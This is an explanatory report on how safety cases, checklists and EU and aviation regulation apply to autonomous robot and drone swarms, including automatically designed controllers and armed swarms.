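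Bringing the drones down creates further risks. If they land immediately, they may come down on people or in water. The Melbourne investigators noted that calling them all back at once risks collisions. Landing them one at a time avoids this but takes longer. At one landing every two seconds, the last of 500 drones would have to hover for almost 17 minutes.

Stopping robots on the ground can cause harm too. If the cloakroom robots halt wherever they are, some may block the fire exit. Their stop command would first have to move them out of the way.

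## Making and judging the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators already require one in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). The argument starts from a claim, such as "the swarm never blocks the fire exit", and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which also shows the assumptions behind each claim. If an assumption stops being true, the claims that depend on it are no longer supported.

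Engineers can usually trace a hazard in a conventional machine to a part, such as a brake or a line of code. In a swarm, the hazard may come from interactions between robots that all work correctly, as when three of them stand side by side and block a doorway. Someone who wrote the controller by hand can explain what each rule was for. If an automatic search produced the controller, the only known reason for a rule may be that controllers with it scored higher. The safety case then has to rest on the objective function, the set of controllers the search could produce, and tests of the whole swarm.

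### From AMLAS to AERoS

Machine learning had already created a similar difficulty, because training data replaces much of the written specification that engineers would normally check. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) responded with *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages that run alongside development, and at the end of each, engineers fill in a template for part of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars and counts 34 pieces of evidence in total.

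AMLAS covers only the learned component of a system and deals mainly with learning from labelled examples, such as pictures of road signs. Separate guidance called SACE covers the whole system in eight stages, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted AMLAS for swarms. They point out that existing standards for industrial and service robots cover individual robots but not swarm-level safety. They kept the six stages but treated emergence rather than learning as the source of difficulty. Their case study is the cloakroom swarm, which stores and returns belongings at events with 50 to 10,000 people.

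| Stage | What engineers produce | Evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the whole swarm | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the robots, the site and the intended collective behaviour |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits for normal operation, faults and the worst case | Expert review and simulation |
| 3. Data | Test environments, measurements and limits on what each robot can know | A written justification that these fit the requirements |
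| 4. Behaviour | A controller and a log of design decisions | The developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | A record of which requirements the swarm meets | Physical tests, simulation or formal models |
| 6. Deployment | The swarm on its real hardware, with a log of expected differences from the tests | Trials in realistic conditions, with a way to shut down the whole swarm |

The second stage is the most detailed, with 28 example requirements. One is that robots must stay below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of an attendee. The numbers depend on the site. In the 4 m square laboratory, an attendee in the middle is within 3 m of every point on the floor, so the whole swarm would have to slow down.

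Some limits are also too precise to test in practice. A healthy swarm must have fewer than one high-impact collision a day, which three days without one would support with 95% confidence. If a tenth of the robots lose communication, collisions must rise by less than 0.1%, or at most 0.001 extra collisions a day. Ruling out even that rate would take about 3,000 days without a collision, which is more than eight years.

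A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked all but one in simulation. They did not simulate the requirement that everyone near the robots carry a device that sends that person's location to the robots. If the robots rely on this device to slow down near people, the speed limits depend on that requirement.

The third stage separates measures of performance, such as deliveries per hour, from measures of safety, such as the force of a collision. It also requires exact definitions. For example, a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the zone and no robot is touching it. Without the second condition, a search could find controllers that score by holding boxes inside the zone and never letting go.

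AERoS allows controllers that people designed by hand, copied from nature or evolved, but developers must explain in the fourth stage's log how the design meets each requirement. An automatic process can record its objective function, simulator settings and every candidate it tried, which is more than most human designers write down. Developers can use this record to show how the search found the controller, but they still have to explain why the controller should be safe.

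In the fifth stage, the method depends on the requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest physical or simulated tests for motor faults, because a broken wheel is hard to model formally. They suggest a probabilistic state machine for estimating how long robots stand still.

### What researchers have tested since

The AERoS article doesn't include a worked example of the whole process. The same group's later cloakroom experiment checked two rules. It checked only the fire-exit rule on physical robots, and the swarm broke that rule. None of the 28 example requirements mentions a fire exit, although the first stage of AERoS gives blocked paths as an example of a hazard. A hazard can therefore appear in the analysis without leading to a requirement.

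Abeywickrama and colleagues propose fixing the problem by putting a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it, then repeating the checks. The experiment is evidence that these checks can expose an unsafe design, but it did not test whether following all six stages makes a swarm safer.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to controllers that learn from rewards. Its example is a single simulated vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10% and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

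In 500 random trials, the trained vehicle reached the goal 60.8% of the time, hit the obstacle in 5.4% of missions and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues count this as meeting all three requirements, but the evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. With 500 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 65%. An average of 15.5 steps also doesn't show that every mission stayed below 20.

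A separate verification team then started the vehicle close to the obstacle in 250 trials. It reached the goal 57.6% of the time and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so it failed two of the three requirements. The developers had not seen the verification plan. This precaution is also useful for automatic design, because a search can adapt to any test it has access to.

Formal evidence needs independent checking as well. The formula printed for the model checker swaps the codes for hitting the obstacle and reaching the goal, so as written it requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest this is only a misprint.

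Engineers have applied AMLAS to real products, including a wildfire alarm and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues describe the published studies as some evidence that the method is applicable, and say more case studies are under way.

### A checklist for safe swarms

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, take a broader view. They propose ten questions that engineers should answer before deploying a swarm:

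- Is this an ethical use of a swarm?
- Does it comply with the law?
- Can people analyse its failures afterwards?
- Can users intervene to prevent unwanted behaviour?
- Can individual robots cause physical harm, and can the swarm?
- Can the behaviour of individual robots be unsafe, and can a failure of the collective behaviour?
- Can someone hack individual robots, or subvert the swarm?

AERoS has requirements for collisions and for contact with people, but none for security, legal compliance or records that investigators could use after an accident. It leaves ethics and regulation to future work. For accountability, Hunt and Hauert suggest a "black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder, either on the robots or in an external camera system.

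The questions are tried on an imaginary swarm of 100 "bubblebots", small floating robots that measure pollution in a harbour and display it with coloured lights. A bubblebot can do harm without touching anything, since a false alarm could disrupt the harbour and a missed reading could leave pollution undetected. Each robot would carry a signature that the others recognise, to keep out impostors, but a hacked bubblebot might still have a valid one.

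The answers can also conflict. When the operator sends a stop message, all the bubblebots gather in one area for collection. But Hunt and Hauert warn that if all the robots accumulate in one place, they could damage boats or the harbour. An engineer would have to choose a collection area away from boats, or bring the robots in a few at a time.

The checklist sets no thresholds, so two engineers could give different answers about the same swarm. It is most useful for finding topics that a safety case has left out. For an automatically designed swarm, engineers could also ask which kinds of harm the objective function ignores and how many controllers failed the final tests before this one passed.

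### Approving a controller or the method that produces it

Fiorella's van needs a new controller for every garden. A regulator could approve each of these controllers or approve the software that designs them.

The argument for approving each controller separately is that it is the exact program the robots run. A design method with good average results can still produce a bad controller, which puts people in the garden where it runs at risk. Hunt and Hauert suggest that swarm approval could draw on the US process for approving medicines, in which the regulator judges a particular drug, not a laboratory's general ability to discover drugs. But showing a failure rate below 1% takes about ten hours of runs without a failure, which is too long for Fiorella, who visits three or four gardens a day.

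Approving the method lets one round of testing cover many missions. Testers measure how often the method's controllers fail across a sample of gardens, and Fiorella could then start work as soon as her computers finish a design.

Even a good result would leave a substantial risk. If 1% of gardens get a controller that fails and she serves 750 to 1,000 gardens a year, about eight to ten will go wrong. If testers run each controller only once, they also can't tell whether every garden has a 1% chance of failure on each visit or one garden in a hundred has a controller that fails every time. They would need to run each controller several times to find out.

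The approval would also cover only gardens like those in the test. If no test garden had a pond, someone has to check for ponds in a customer's garden before the robots start. Fiorella's customers fill in a form, so the software could refuse any garden outside the approved class if the form covers the relevant features, such as ponds.

EU machinery law has procedures that resemble both approaches. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists type-examination, full quality assurance and unit verification among the annexes of the Machinery Regulation. In type-examination, an outside body examines a design. Under full quality assurance, it approves the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing products. Unit verification means checking each machine individually. These procedures were not written for a program that designs a new controller every few hours.

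A compromise would be to approve the robots, the modules, the safety filter and the search software once, then require automatic checks of each new controller. This works best for harms that the fixed parts can prevent whatever the controller does. For example, a filter can keep robots from hitting each other, but it can't guarantee they won't jam in front of a gate.

For a warehouse with one layout, it is better to approve the controller, because the team pays for the tests only once. For a service like Fiorella's, approving the method is reasonable if the fixed parts prevent serious harm and the remaining failures are minor, such as an unmown lawn. If a failure could injure someone and only the controller can prevent it, average results across gardens are not enough.

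### What to redo after a change

A safety claim holds only in the context it was made for. Paterson and colleagues repeat their deployment checks whenever someone updates a component. In their example, developers train a network with one software library, but the vehicle's computer needs a lighter version that stores the weights less precisely. The developers must then repeat the verification on the real hardware, even though they haven't retrained the network.

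For a swarm, the work depends on the change:

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What engineers need to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New site or mission | Tests of individual sensors and motors | Hazard analysis, objective function, controller design and tests of the group |
| New sensor or motor | Requirements for the mission | The simulator's model of the robot, the filter's margins and tests on real robots |
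| More robots | Tests of one robot on its own | Tests at the new size and density, including radio traffic and the stop command |
| New controller for the same mission | Requirements, and test scenarios that the search has not used | All tests and proofs of the collective behaviour |

Even a small change to the controller can invalidate the evidence about how the group behaves. In the two-state machine, for example, lowering the chance of restarting makes each stop longer, which could turn a moving crowd into a jam. Engineers can justify reusing old results only if they can explain why the change doesn't affect those results.

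Experience in use can also show that the hazard analysis needs revising. Paterson and colleagues describe a new hazard that emerged after the deployment of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Checking it against the existing requirements would not have found this problem, so the team had to reconsider its original list of hazards.

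Redesigning controllers in the field leaves no time for the usual tests. Ten hours of clean runs would be enough to test one controller, but a language model that takes six minutes per program could write 100 in that time. Garzón Ramos and Hauert leave open whether a swarm in the real world should follow fixed rules or keep learning.

If the swarm redesigns its controllers, the safety case has to cover that process. It should specify which code the process can never alter, which checks a new controller must pass, and which approved controller the robots return to if the new one fails. Protecting the code that detects stuck robots would have prevented the failures in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Engineers would still lack evidence about how the swarm behaves under each new controller, so they would have to rely on the fixed limits for safety.

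### Machinery, AI and aviation law

In the EU, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, notes in its publication *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that there is no transitional phase in which manufacturers can choose between the two.

The new regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of higher-risk product. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, one category is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". Another is machinery with such systems built in.

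This wording matters for how engineers divide up a swarm's software. If robots evolve their own collision avoidance while they work, the swarm probably belongs in one of these categories. If they evolve only their search strategy and a fixed, hand-written filter prevents collisions, the self-evolving part does not ensure the safety function. A network that engineers train in advance and then freeze is less clear, because its behaviour was learned but no longer changes.

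According to CEMA, a trade association for agricultural machinery, the manufacturer's risk assessment must also consider how a self-evolving machine will behave after it goes on sale, and the machine must store data on each decision made by safety-related software.

The AI Act imposes further duties on systems it classes as high-risk, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to a summary by Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products.

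The same law changed how the AI Act treats machinery. EUROGIP, a French body for occupational risk, explains that the act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery, so in principle a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a ground swarm that counts as machinery falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation.

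The manufacturer is normally responsible, but under the Machinery Regulation, someone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. Substantial modifications include digital changes that the manufacturer did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. A customer who installs an unapproved design program might therefore become responsible for what it produces. If the manufacturer sold the swarm with that program, the redesign was planned, and the manufacturer's assessment should cover it.

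Aviation law regulates drone swarms by regulating the operation and its pilot. In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules lets one person fly only one small drone at a time, unless the regulator grants a waiver. In the EU, operators who want one pilot to fly several drones generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment of the operation. Neither rule sets a specific standard for emergent behaviour. The 2026 omnibus also changed the EU's civil aviation regulation, but only to make a technical correction about how future aviation rules should take account of the AI Act.

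### Armed swarms

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military use. In many of the large drone attacks that news reports call swarms, the drones fly separate, preplanned routes with little or no coordination. Coordinated groups have been smaller. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian forces were using software that lets a few drones coordinate an attack among themselves after people choose the target.

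States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Maaike Verbruggen (2019), in a paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, argues that human control over swarms is a wider problem than these talks cover, partly because a swarm is dispersed. Verbruggen also warns that people can lose control when they stop judging a machine's information independently, even if they still formally approve each decision. An operator who receives a single recommendation produced by a hundred drones may have little basis for questioning it.

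Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit where, when and for how long others may operate. Many governments support a binding treaty. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States has preferred non-binding commitments. The talks require consensus, so a few states can prevent agreement.

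A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test of predictability, which is difficult to write for swarms. Regulators could know how many targets a swarm will probably hit and still know little about whether it could attack civilians. An enemy will also try to jam, deceive or capture the drones, so test-range trials without such interference cannot put a bound on the failure rate in combat.
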